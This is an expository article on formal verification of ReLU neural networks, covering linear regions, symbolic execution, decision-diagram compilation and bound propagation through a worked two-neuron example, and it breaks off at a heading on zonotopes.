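# Formal analysis of neural networks by symbolic methods and abstraction, and how it scales

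## What a formal analysis of a neural network is

A formal analysis of a neural network is a mathematical proof, usually constructed by a program, about how the network behaves on every input in a given set. The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. They apply to a trained network because it is also a program, a fixed list of arithmetic operations that turns some numbers into others. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing. In 1948 Turing described simple trainable networks, which he called "unorganized machines", and in 1949 he proved a short factorial routine correct one instruction at a time, with a small lemma for each. Proofs about networks still work this way, neuron by neuron, although the two subjects had almost nothing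 to do with each other for most of the years in between.

### Layers, weights and linear regions

A network passes its inputs through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. In most work on formal analysis, the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without the ReLUs, every layer after the first would be redundant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

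Two hidden neurons are enough to show what an analysis involves. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The first neuron has weights 1 and 1, the second has 1 and −1, and all biases are zero. Each ReLU either passes its input on (it is active) or outputs zero (it is inactive). If we fix which neurons are active, y is a single linear formula. A linear region is a set of inputs on which no ReLU switches between active and inactive. Here the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square and cut it into four triangular regions.

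| Triangle | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, all along the edge x1 = 1 |
| Top | ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| Bottom | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| Left | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The triangles cover the square, so the true maximum of y is 2. Evaluating the network at just five points gives the same answer. A linear formula on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, and the four triangles have only five distinct corners, which are the centre of the square and the square's own corners. The network outputs 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other three, so y is at most 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

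The number of regions in a network can depend on how a region is defined. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in use that do not agree. They give a six-neuron network that has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. Grouping inputs by which neurons are active, as in the table, gives seven. The network with two hidden neurons has four regions under all six definitions.

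### Testing and proof

Developers usually judge a network by testing it on a finite set of inputs and, as *DeepSafe* (2017) notes, expect it to do as well on new ones. Suppose someone conjectures that y never exceeds 1.99. This is false, but the inputs that refute it lie in a thin strip along the right-hand edge of the square, about a quarter of one per cent of its area. A hundred random inputs would all miss the strip nearly four times in five. The statement that y is at most 2 is true and passes every test, but no number of passed tests proves it.

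A network with two inputs is an easy case, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the usual search can miss a failure. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN planted such failures in small networks to make SoundnessBench, a set of problems that appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The team designed them to be difficult to find with projected gradient descent, a standard way to search for bad inputs.

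Testing a neural network proves a claim about it only if the tests cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies small transformers (the architecture behind language models) that pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Such a model has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. This is impossible in practice for a network that takes 784-pixel images, because even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have 237 digits.

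A proof then has to use what is inside the network, as in the triangle example. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, identifies network verification as the only technique in its class that can determine whether any input in a declared set changes a component's output. Verification provides a certificate with its answer, whereas testing provides a score. The guarantee covers only the declared set, so a proof about every image within a small distance of one photograph does not carry over to a different photograph.

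### Properties and verdicts

A proof establishes a property, which is a statement about the network's outputs that should hold for every input in a given set. One example is "for all x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], y is at most 2". Another comes from the prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks score the possible manoeuvres, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The property is that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs and tested it on these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle.

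Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. For most networks, therefore, analysts cannot prove full correctness, as Turing did for the factorial routine, and they study narrower properties instead. The most studied is local robustness, which means that all inputs within a given distance of one input receive the same classification. For a greyscale image, the distance might be 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Local robustness is popular partly because analysts can state it without knowing anything about the task. Stating the aircraft property required an expert, and Albarghouthi is among those who think that choosing the right properties is harder than proving them.

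A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute properties of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes this task as a search for a counterexample, an input in the given set whose output breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds. For a ReLU network with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, an exact answer is always possible in principle, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

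In practice, a verifier may also run out of time or stop without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest scores results. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The heavy penalty fits the purpose of the tools. A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Reluplex and the analysis by triangles are both sound and complete.

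Many faster tools give up completeness and work with an over-approximation, a description that includes every behaviour the network has and possibly others. If every behaviour in the description satisfies the property, so does the network. If one violates it, the network may never show that behaviour, so the tool cannot tell whether the property holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, calls this a "don't know" state. In the example, h1 and h2 can each reach 2, so a description that omits the link between them allows y = 4, although h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is zero.

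### Two methods from program analysis

Symbolic execution dates from the mid-1970s. In 1975 Boyer, Elspas and Levitt presented *SELECT*, an experimental system meant as a compromise between automatic program proving and ad hoc debugging. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, took a similar middle course and ran programs on symbols instead of numbers. A routine that adds three integers then returns the formula a1 + a2 + a3, and that single run covers every possible input. At each IF statement, the system checks whether the path condition, the list of assumptions it has collected about the inputs, already determines the result of the test. If it does, execution continues down one branch. Otherwise execution forks, and each copy adds its own assumption to the list. King's small language allowed only one test, whether an expression is non-negative, which is also the test a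 ReLU applies to its input.

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, proposed it as a single framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. The simplest description is an interval. For example, the instruction "add 1" turns [0, 10] into [1, 11], which covers infinitely many runs in one step. For the method to be sound, the result of each step must contain every value the real program could produce there, but it may also contain values the program could not produce. Albarghouthi gives the example of the pairs (x, x) with x between 0 and 1, which form a diagonal line. The smallest pair of intervals that contains them describes the whole unit square, including points such as (0, 1) that are not on the line.

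Ordinary programs have loops, which cause problems for both methods. King conceded that the tree of forks is infinite for most programs. Patrick Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation* rules out complete tools for programs in general, because the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every program. A ReLU network has no loops, so its tree of forks is finite and complete verifiers can exist. A recurrent network, which reads sequences, appears to have a loop, but the length of the input fixes the number of rounds in advance.

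Every ReLU introduces a branch. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) writes the function as a conditional, "if x >= 0 then x else 0". Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) used the same idea in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* to translate networks into ordinary imperative code, where each pattern of active and inactive neurons becomes a path. Their example network for classifying handwritten digits has 784 inputs followed by only four layers of ten neurons. Thirty ReLUs already allow 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the reason for the limited scalability of solvers that split each ReLU into two cases.

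Some activation patterns cannot occur. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) gives the example of a network whose two hidden neurons receive x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. When one is active the other must be off, so away from the line x1 = x2 only two of the four patterns exist. Even a single path can be hard to analyze. Gopinath and colleagues report that building the path condition for one image can take considerable time, and that a condition with a single symbolic pixel can be hard for a modern solver to handle.

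King treated integers as unbounded and ignored overflow. Many network verifiers make a similar idealisation by modelling the network in exact real arithmetic, although it runs in rounded arithmetic.

### What a technique costs and what it preserves

Three techniques build on these two methods. Symbolic propagation carries formulas in the input variables through the layers in place of numbers, as the table of triangles does for the small example. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) adds such formulas to abstract interpretation to preserve some of the links between neurons. Sharing lets an analysis store a neuron's formula and reason about it once, instead of copying it into the formulas of the many neurons it feeds in the next layer. Summaries replace a group of neurons, a layer or a whole network with a smaller description, such as one neuron that stands in for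 both h1 and h2.

For each technique, we can ask how the time and memory it needs grow as networks get larger, and what its result preserves. A full symbolic description preserves everything but may be too long to write down. A smaller description might preserve an upper bound on y but not y itself, or a classifier's predicted class but not the scores that determine it.

What a summary of a network preserves also matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. They often produce a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to be responsible for one behaviour. A circuit, like any other explanation of a network, is a summary of it and can be tested as one.

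Suppose someone tests the small network on inputs with x2 = 0 and explains it as "double x1 if it is positive, otherwise output zero". The explanation is exact on those inputs and throughout the left and right triangles, which together make up half of the square. It also gives the correct maximum. But at (0, 1) the network outputs 1 and the explanation gives 0. Because the explanation never gives a higher value than the network, it cannot by itself support any upper bound on y.

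Hadad and colleagues found the same weakness in circuits derived from sampling, which matched the network at the sampled points but stopped matching after tiny changes to the input. They use a verifier to certify that the circuit and network agree, within a stated tolerance, over a whole region of inputs. Gross and colleagues use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then examine the proof's length and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof far shorter than running the model on all 16.8 million inputs. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

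## Exact symbolic descriptions and shared sub-expressions

An exact description of a ReLU network omits nothing, unlike an explanation such as "double x1 if it is positive", which is short because it is incomplete. The most direct form of exact description is a list with one entry for each linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, define it as a finite set of pairs, each containing a region and the linear formula that the network computes there.

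### One formula per region

To write an entry, choose a state (active or inactive) for every neuron, replace its ReLU accordingly, and add the inequality under which the choice is correct. If both neurons of the example network are active, h1 is x1 + x2 and h2 is x1 − x2. Then y is 2·x1, and the entry applies where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The four possible choices give a complete description of the network on the square:

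| Region | Inequalities that bound it | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2·x1 |
| Top | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 | 0 | x1 + x2 |
| Bottom | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ −1 | 0 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
| Left | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x1 ≥ −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each triangle needs only one side of the square as a constraint. In the right-hand triangle, the two diagonals and x1 ≤ 1 already keep x2 between −1 and 1, so the square's other limits are redundant.

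Likewise, in a deeper network, once the state of every first-layer neuron is fixed, the input to each second-layer neuron is a linear formula in the original inputs, and the sign of that formula gives the next inequality. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* represents the same information as a decision tree. In the example, the tree first tests whether x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then whether x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and each branch ends with a formula for y.

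The list can also be used to work backwards from outputs to inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the weakest precondition of a set of outputs, which is the set of all inputs that lead to it. For "y is at least 1", the right triangle contributes the points with x1 ≥ 1/2, the top triangle those with x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and the bottom triangle those with x1 − x2 ≥ 1. The left triangle contributes nothing. The combined shape has a notch, because the network outputs 1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1) but 0 at the point halfway between them. No single set of linear inequalities describes this shape, although each region's share of it is a convex polygon.

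### Cutting a slice of the input, layer by layer

An analysis tool has to find the regions without trying every pattern of active and inactive neurons. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) does this one layer at a time. It starts with a single polygon of inputs and computes the value each neuron in the layer receives at the polygon's corners. If a neuron receives a positive value at one corner and a negative value at another, the line where it switches crosses the polygon, and SyReNN cuts the polygon along that line. Checking the corners is enough because all earlier layers are linear on the polygon. When no switching line crosses any polygon, the tool moves to the next layer.

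In the running example, x1 + x2 takes the values −2, 0, 2 and 0 at the corners of the square, so the first cut follows the diagonal from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). On the upper triangle, the second neuron receives −2 at (−1, 1), 0 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). Its input is also zero at the centre of the square, halfway along the edge from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The second cut runs from the centre to (1, 1) and separates the top triangle from the right one. The lower half splits in the same way.

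If no polygon needs to be cut, the work for a layer grows only with the number of polygons and corners. In the worst case, the number of polygons grows exponentially, but Sotoudeh and Thakur did not observe this in their experiments.

SyReNN accepts only lines and polygons as input sets, although these can lie in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A polygon is easy to store as an ordered list of corners, because each pair of neighbours in the list forms an edge. To cut a shape with more dimensions, a tool needs a record of how its corners, edges and faces fit together, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the overhead of keeping this record was too large. Storing a shape as a list of inequalities avoids the record, but the rounding errors compound from layer to layer, whereas an error in a corner only puts that corner slightly out of place.

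An exact description of a network along a line is enough to check other tools. Integrated Gradients, a method that scores how much each pixel contributed to a classification, averages the network's gradient along the straight line between two images. The usual implementations estimated this average by sampling points on the line, but SyReNN can compute it exactly as a finite sum because the gradient is constant within each region. Comparison with the exact values showed that the existing sampling was too inaccurate, and the sampling rule in the official implementation was changed as a result. Processing 100 lines took 21 seconds for a small image network and just over ten minutes for a large one.

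For polygons, the main test was one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur took eight two-dimensional slices of its inputs, in which the other aircraft's position varies while its heading and both speeds stay fixed. Each slice contained 30,769 to 38,965 regions, which SyReNN found in 10 to 13 seconds. The result is an exact map of which manoeuvre the network recommends at each position. DeepPoly, which computes over-approximations, took 8 to 10 seconds with the slice divided into 625 cells and could not classify most of the interesting area. With 10,000 cells, it took more than two minutes and was still imprecise.

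Such a map is a proof only for its own slice, not for the headings and speeds between slices. SyReNN also computes with rounded numbers, so a strict proof would need a second pass in exact arithmetic.

### Enumerating every region

Some tools list the regions in all input dimensions at once. The one that Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, built for control systems starts in one region, works out which inequalities really bound it, and crosses each boundary by switching the neurons that change state there. Later layers can subdivide each first-layer region independently of its neighbours, so many processors can work in parallel. Regions do not have many neighbours to visit, either. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all choices of weights, the average is at most twice the number of inputs, however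 wide or deep the network is. The main cost is therefore the number of regions. Yarbrough and colleagues report these figures on a 64-core processor:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 4.6 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 |

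The number of neurons is a poor guide to the number of regions. The network with 640 neurons has 236 regions, while the one with 48 has more than 31,000. The last two networks both have eight inputs, but the larger has four times as many neurons and more than 8,000 times as many regions. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that real counts are much lower than the limit of 2ⁿ for n neurons, but still very high even for a very small network.

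Listing a network's linear regions can be worthwhile when there are few enough of them. Yarbrough and colleagues wanted to prove that a robot arm with two joints settles at its resting position. The proof requires a quantity that decreases along every motion of the arm, and they trained a ReLU network to compute one. The network is linear within each region, so the only remaining difficulty is the arm's own equations. Listing the regions and checking them one by one took 143 seconds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in the 2026 verification competition, worked on the whole input set at once and had no answer after an hour. On an easier system with three variables, Vibecheck was slightly faster than the region method. None of the systems had more than ten variables, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image.

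### Twenty neurons and 1,024 pieces

A network can have few neurons, a single input and still an enormous number of regions. The standard example is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x between 0 and 1/2, only the first ReLU is active, and T(x) = 2x. Between 1/2 and 1, both are active, and T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

A second copy of T can take the first copy's output as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output forms a complete tent. It forms another as x goes from 1/2 to 1. The four pieces are 4x, 2 − 4x, 4x − 2 and 4 − 4x. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies use 2k neurons and produce 2ᵏ pieces. Ten copies have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, and twenty copies have 40 neurons and more than a million pieces. Any list of regions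 for the ten-copy network needs 1,024 entries, because neighbouring pieces have opposite slopes and cannot be merged.

Telgarsky used this function in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) to show what depth can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the theorem. For every large enough L, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute exactly with depth and neuron count both on the order of L². No ReLU network with at most L layers and at most 2ᴸ neurons can approximate it closely, because the linear pieces of such a network are too long to follow all the oscillations. The deep network is small because it reuses the same module, and a list of regions doesn't record that reuse.

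### Storing each sub-expression once

The argument appears twice in the formula for T, so the number of occurrences of x doubles each time we substitute one copy of T into the next and write out the result in full. The full formula for ten nested copies of T, written as a tree, has 5,116 nodes. This counts one node for each ReLU, each subtraction of 1/2, each weighted sum and each occurrence of x.

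The alternative is to store the formula as a graph, in which several arrows can lead to the same node. Each copy of T needs four nodes: a ReLU, a subtraction, a second ReLU and a weighted sum. Both ReLUs refer to the single node that holds the previous copy's result. Including one node for x, ten copies need 41 nodes. Twenty copies need 81 nodes as a graph and over five million as a tree.

A program can find such repetitions by hash-consing. It builds the formula from the inputs upwards and keeps a table of the nodes it has created. Before creating a node, it forms a key from the operation and the identity numbers of the node's arguments, for example "ReLU of node 7". If the key is already in the table, the program reuses the existing node; otherwise it creates a new one and records it. Identical sub-terms therefore always share one node, and the program can check whether two sub-terms are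 identical by comparing their identity numbers.

Hash-consing shares only terms with the same form. It gives x1 + x2 and x2 + x1 different keys unless the program first sorts the arguments, and it cannot detect that (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) equals 2·x1. An e-graph can represent these equalities. It groups nodes into classes of expressions that always have the same value, and each node takes classes as its arguments instead of individual nodes. When a rule such as a + b = b + a shows that two expressions are equal, the program merges their classes. It then merges the classes of larger terms that differ only in which of the two expressions they contain, such as ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x2 + x1).

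Sharing makes the description smaller, but it does not always make questions about the function easier to answer. In the ten-copy tent map, the result of the ninth copy is a single node, but over the input interval that node still stands for 512 different linear formulas, depending on x. Some questions can be answered without considering each formula separately. For example, the output cannot exceed 1 for an input between 0 and 1, because T maps this interval into itself. Proving this takes two cases, and the same proof works for all ten copies. But 1,024 inputs give an output of exactly 1/2, and a full list of them is equally long however the formula is stored.

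Yes-or-no questions can be just as hard. A small network can encode a logical puzzle with many variables, so that its output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The network's graph is about as short as the puzzle's description, but a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach 1 could also determine quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution.

### Splitting only where a question needs it

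*Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a shared graph with regions that a program creates only on demand. The program stores each bounding inequality, called a guard, once in a common library, so a region is a list of guard numbers. An e-graph with hash-consing holds the formulas. When the program tightens the bound on a shared term, the tighter bound applies in every formula that contains the term.

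The program begins with the whole input set as one region. For each neuron, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's input over a region. If the upper bound is zero or less, the neuron is inactive there, and if the lower bound is zero or more, it is active. The program adds a guard and splits the region only when neither holds, and it leaves all other regions unchanged. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, gives the exact range of a linear formula. The bound on a sum is the sum of its terms' bounds, and the bound on a maximum is the largest of its terms' bounds.

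To check whether y ever exceeds 2 in the two-neuron network, the program first bounds h1 and h2 separately, which gives a loose upper bound of 4. It then splits the input region along x1 + x2 = 0. On the lower side, h1 is zero and h2 is at most 2, so y is at most 2 whatever the second neuron's state. On the upper side the bound is still 4, so the program splits again along x1 − x2 = 0. This gives the top and right triangles, and in each of them y is a single linear formula that never exceeds 2. The proof uses three regions, while the full list has four. If the program had stopped after the first split, its upper bound of 4 would still have been correct.

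Duan and colleagues prove that the bounds are always valid and that a further split never makes them worse. On a region where every relevant neuron has a fixed state, the lower and upper bounds are equal and the description is exact. They also show that s splits produce at most s + 1 regions, and that the graph grows in proportion to the number of new guards. These results describe growth in terms of splits, but they do not limit the number of splits required to answer a question, which can still be exponential.

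The experiments are small. For 9,760 handwritten digits that a network with 128 and 64 hidden neurons classified correctly, the program extracted the linear formula that applies at each image. The formulas matched the original network to about one part in a million. Duan and colleagues then attacked the 50 images where the formula was steepest and the 50 where it was flattest, and succeeded on all of the first group and 14 per cent of the second. In an image network, moving the picture by one pixel left the predicted class unchanged in 85 per cent of cases.

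A third experiment used a network that classifies the 34 members of a karate club from their friendships. The program estimated how much each of 16 internal channels could influence the output. Removing the five most influential channels lowered accuracy from 100 to 97.06 per cent, which means one more member was misclassified.

The first two experiments used individual inputs, which need no splitting. The third searched over a set of inputs, but it estimated upper bounds by evaluating the formula at a single point in each region, and Duan and colleagues say that such bounds are not guaranteed until the region is fully refined. They did not compare running times with any existing verifier. An appendix explains how to correct a possible sign error in the code for inactive neurons, which would produce the wrong region. The theorems support the design, but the experiments give little evidence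 of how large a network the method can handle. It cannot handle transformers without further approximation, because attention multiplies variable quantities together.

### Shared counts in networks with binary weights

Two neurons in an ordinary network almost never have exactly the same weights, so the neurons in a layer have few sub-expressions to share beyond the inputs. In a binarized neural network, every weight and signal is either +1 or −1, so matching weights are common. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs agree with the corresponding weights and outputs +1 if at least half do, as when three out of five agree.

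Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, translate a binarized network into a digital circuit and then into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If two neurons have the same weights on some of their inputs, the circuit can count the matches between those inputs and weights once and use the result for both neurons. Cheng and colleagues call this a factoring, and it saves (m − 1)·j units of counting when m neurons have the same weights on j inputs. In their example, one pair of neurons has the same weights on two inputs and another pair on four, which saves six units in total.

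The weights form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. A factoring is a choice of rows and columns such that the chosen rows agree in every chosen column. Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single best factoring is NP-hard, because a fast method would also find the largest fully connected block in any bipartite graph, a problem already known to be NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best saving either, unless a randomised algorithm can solve SAT problems of size n in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0. The tool therefore uses a fast greedy search that picks the best factoring it finds for each neuron in turn.

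Cheng and colleagues asked whether a network could give high scores to two different classes at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". For digit networks with three layers of 100 neurons, factoring cut a typical run from 2 minutes 16 seconds to 54 seconds. One case that had exceeded the 90-minute limit finished in under 11 minutes. For traffic-sign networks with three layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory on all four questions without factoring and answered each in under ten minutes with it.

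Most of these answers were counterexamples, though, and only two of the 13 questions ended in a proof that no bad input exists. Factoring halved the time for one proof and lengthened the other from 31 minutes to 41. Another question timed out with and without factoring. A smaller formula usually helps a solver, but the solver still has to search through cases, and when it must rule out every case, it can take longer than it would on the original formula.

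### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

Another approach does the hard computation once, in advance. If every input and every neuron's output is 0 or 1, the network computes a Boolean function, which a program can convert into a form that makes many questions easy to answer. *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for neural networks, and *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) extended it from neurons with dozens of inputs to neurons with hundreds.

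An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a Boolean function as a series of tests on its inputs, made one at a time in a fixed order. Each test has two arrows, which lead to another test or to the output, 0 or 1. Identical parts of the diagram appear only once. Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough, and if C is 1, both are necessary. A full tree of tests on C, A and B has seven nodes, but the diagram needs only four. The output depends only on B when C and A are both 0 and when they are both 1, so both paths can lead to the same test. For a given order of inputs, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two networks compute the same function exactly when their reduced diagrams match.

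Even the diagram for one neuron can be too large to build. With n inputs, the known upper limit on its size is about 2^(n/2), which for 256 inputs is far beyond any computer. The limit is much lower if the weights are whole numbers, because it then grows with n times the total size of the weights. Rounding the weights to a few digits has the same effect, but each extra digit makes the total ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tried rounding on a single neuron with 256 inputs that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The neuron was 97.8 per cent accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

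For whole networks, they used sentential decision diagrams, a more compact relative of OBDDs, and combined the neurons' circuits step by step. Their main example is a network that also separates zeros from ones, in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with 98.74 per cent accuracy. It compiled into a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections that completely describes its behaviour on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The network suited the method well because it has only two small convolution layers followed by one output neuron, and no neuron takes more than nine inputs.

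Shi and colleagues used the compiled network to find the smallest set of pixels that determines a classification. For one image of a zero, the set was three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a zero, even though the other 253 can easily be filled in to make the picture look like a one.

They also compared two networks trained to separate ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18 and 96.93 per cent. Over all possible images, changing the first network's answer takes an average of 11.77 pixel changes, and changing the second's takes only 3.62. Nearly all possible images are noise, however, and on real test digits the gap was smaller, 4.47 against 2.61. Ordinary verifiers do not report an average over all possible images, because that requires counting inputs as well as finding one.

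Later work considered only binary networks. *BDD4BNN* (2021) used decision diagrams to answer quantitative questions about binarized networks, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) looked for better ways to build the diagram of a single neuron. In *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, Bertossi and León compiled networks to calculate Shap scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They found this far faster than running the original network repeatedly.

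*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that many calculations on a suitable compiled circuit take time proportional to the circuit's size, but that in the worst case this size grows exponentially with the size of the original formula. Shi and colleagues accept that methods that search for a single counterexample will scale to larger networks than compilation will. A compiled circuit is more useful when someone has many questions about one small network, or needs to know how many inputs have a property and not just whether one exists.

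## Propagating bounds through the layers

Most properties can be checked by knowing the largest or smallest value that an output can take. Bound propagation computes a safe estimate of that value without listing any regions. It carries a compact description of the neurons' possible values through the layers, and wherever a ReLU would create two cases, it substitutes a simpler shape that contains both. Methods differ in how much information they keep about how the neurons' values depend on one another. For the two-neuron network, whose output lies between 0 and 2, they give an upper bound of 4 or 3, depending on the method, and only splitting into cases lowers it to 2.

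### Intervals

Interval propagation gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound. To find the smallest, it swaps the bounds. A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so the bounds are [0, 2] for h1 and h2 and [0, 4] for y. The bounds for h1 and h2 are exact, so all the error comes from the final sum, which treats the two neurons as independent.

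Such errors grow with depth. Suppose x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1] and pass through two layers without ReLUs. The first computes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, and the second computes (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, which equal x1 and x2. Interval propagation nevertheless gives [−2, 2] for each result, and every further pair of such layers doubles the width. After ten pairs the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

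Giving each input its own interval can also describe the input set poorly. The description is exact when the property limits the change to each pixel separately. But when the property limits the total change over all n pixels, the smallest box containing the allowed inputs has n! times the volume of the set itself, as Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation*.

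### Keeping the symbols

An analysis that carries formulas through the layers avoids the doubling. If it records a as x1 + x2 and b as x1 − x2, then x2 cancels and (a + b)/2 simplifies to x1 before the analysis inserts any range. If the analysis replaces a and b with intervals first, x2 can no longer cancel. The verifier ReluVal introduced this method for neural networks in 2018 under the name symbolic interval propagation.

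A formula cannot always pass through a ReLU unchanged. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, a neuron that is always active keeps its formula, and one that is always inactive gets the formula 0. An unstable neuron, whose input can have either sign, gets a new symbol that ranges from 0 to the neuron's upper bound. Later layers treat this symbol like another input.

The gain therefore depends on how many neurons are stable. On the usual square, both neurons in the example are unstable, so y is the sum of two new symbols, each between 0 and 2, and the result is still [0, 4]. If x1 instead ranges from 1 to 2, with x2 still between −1 and 1, both neurons are always active and y = 2·x1. This gives the exact range [2, 4], while intervals alone give [0, 6].

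Local robustness usually concerns small sets of inputs, on which many neurons are stable. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* reports counts for a digit classifier with 1,200 hidden neurons and one image, in which every pixel brighter than 1 − δ could become brighter. With δ = 0.1, plain intervals determined the state of 472 neurons, and intervals with symbols determined 1,176. With δ = 0.6, the counts were 181 and 250. Over three images and six values of δ, the output ranges computed with symbols were about 7 per cent as wide as those computed with plain intervals.

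Better bounds also help slower, complete tools, because a neuron with a known state needs no case split. The same paper reports a test on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in which Reluplex received the bounds before it started. The total time for 25 queries fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours, although two queries took a few seconds longer.

### Zonotopes

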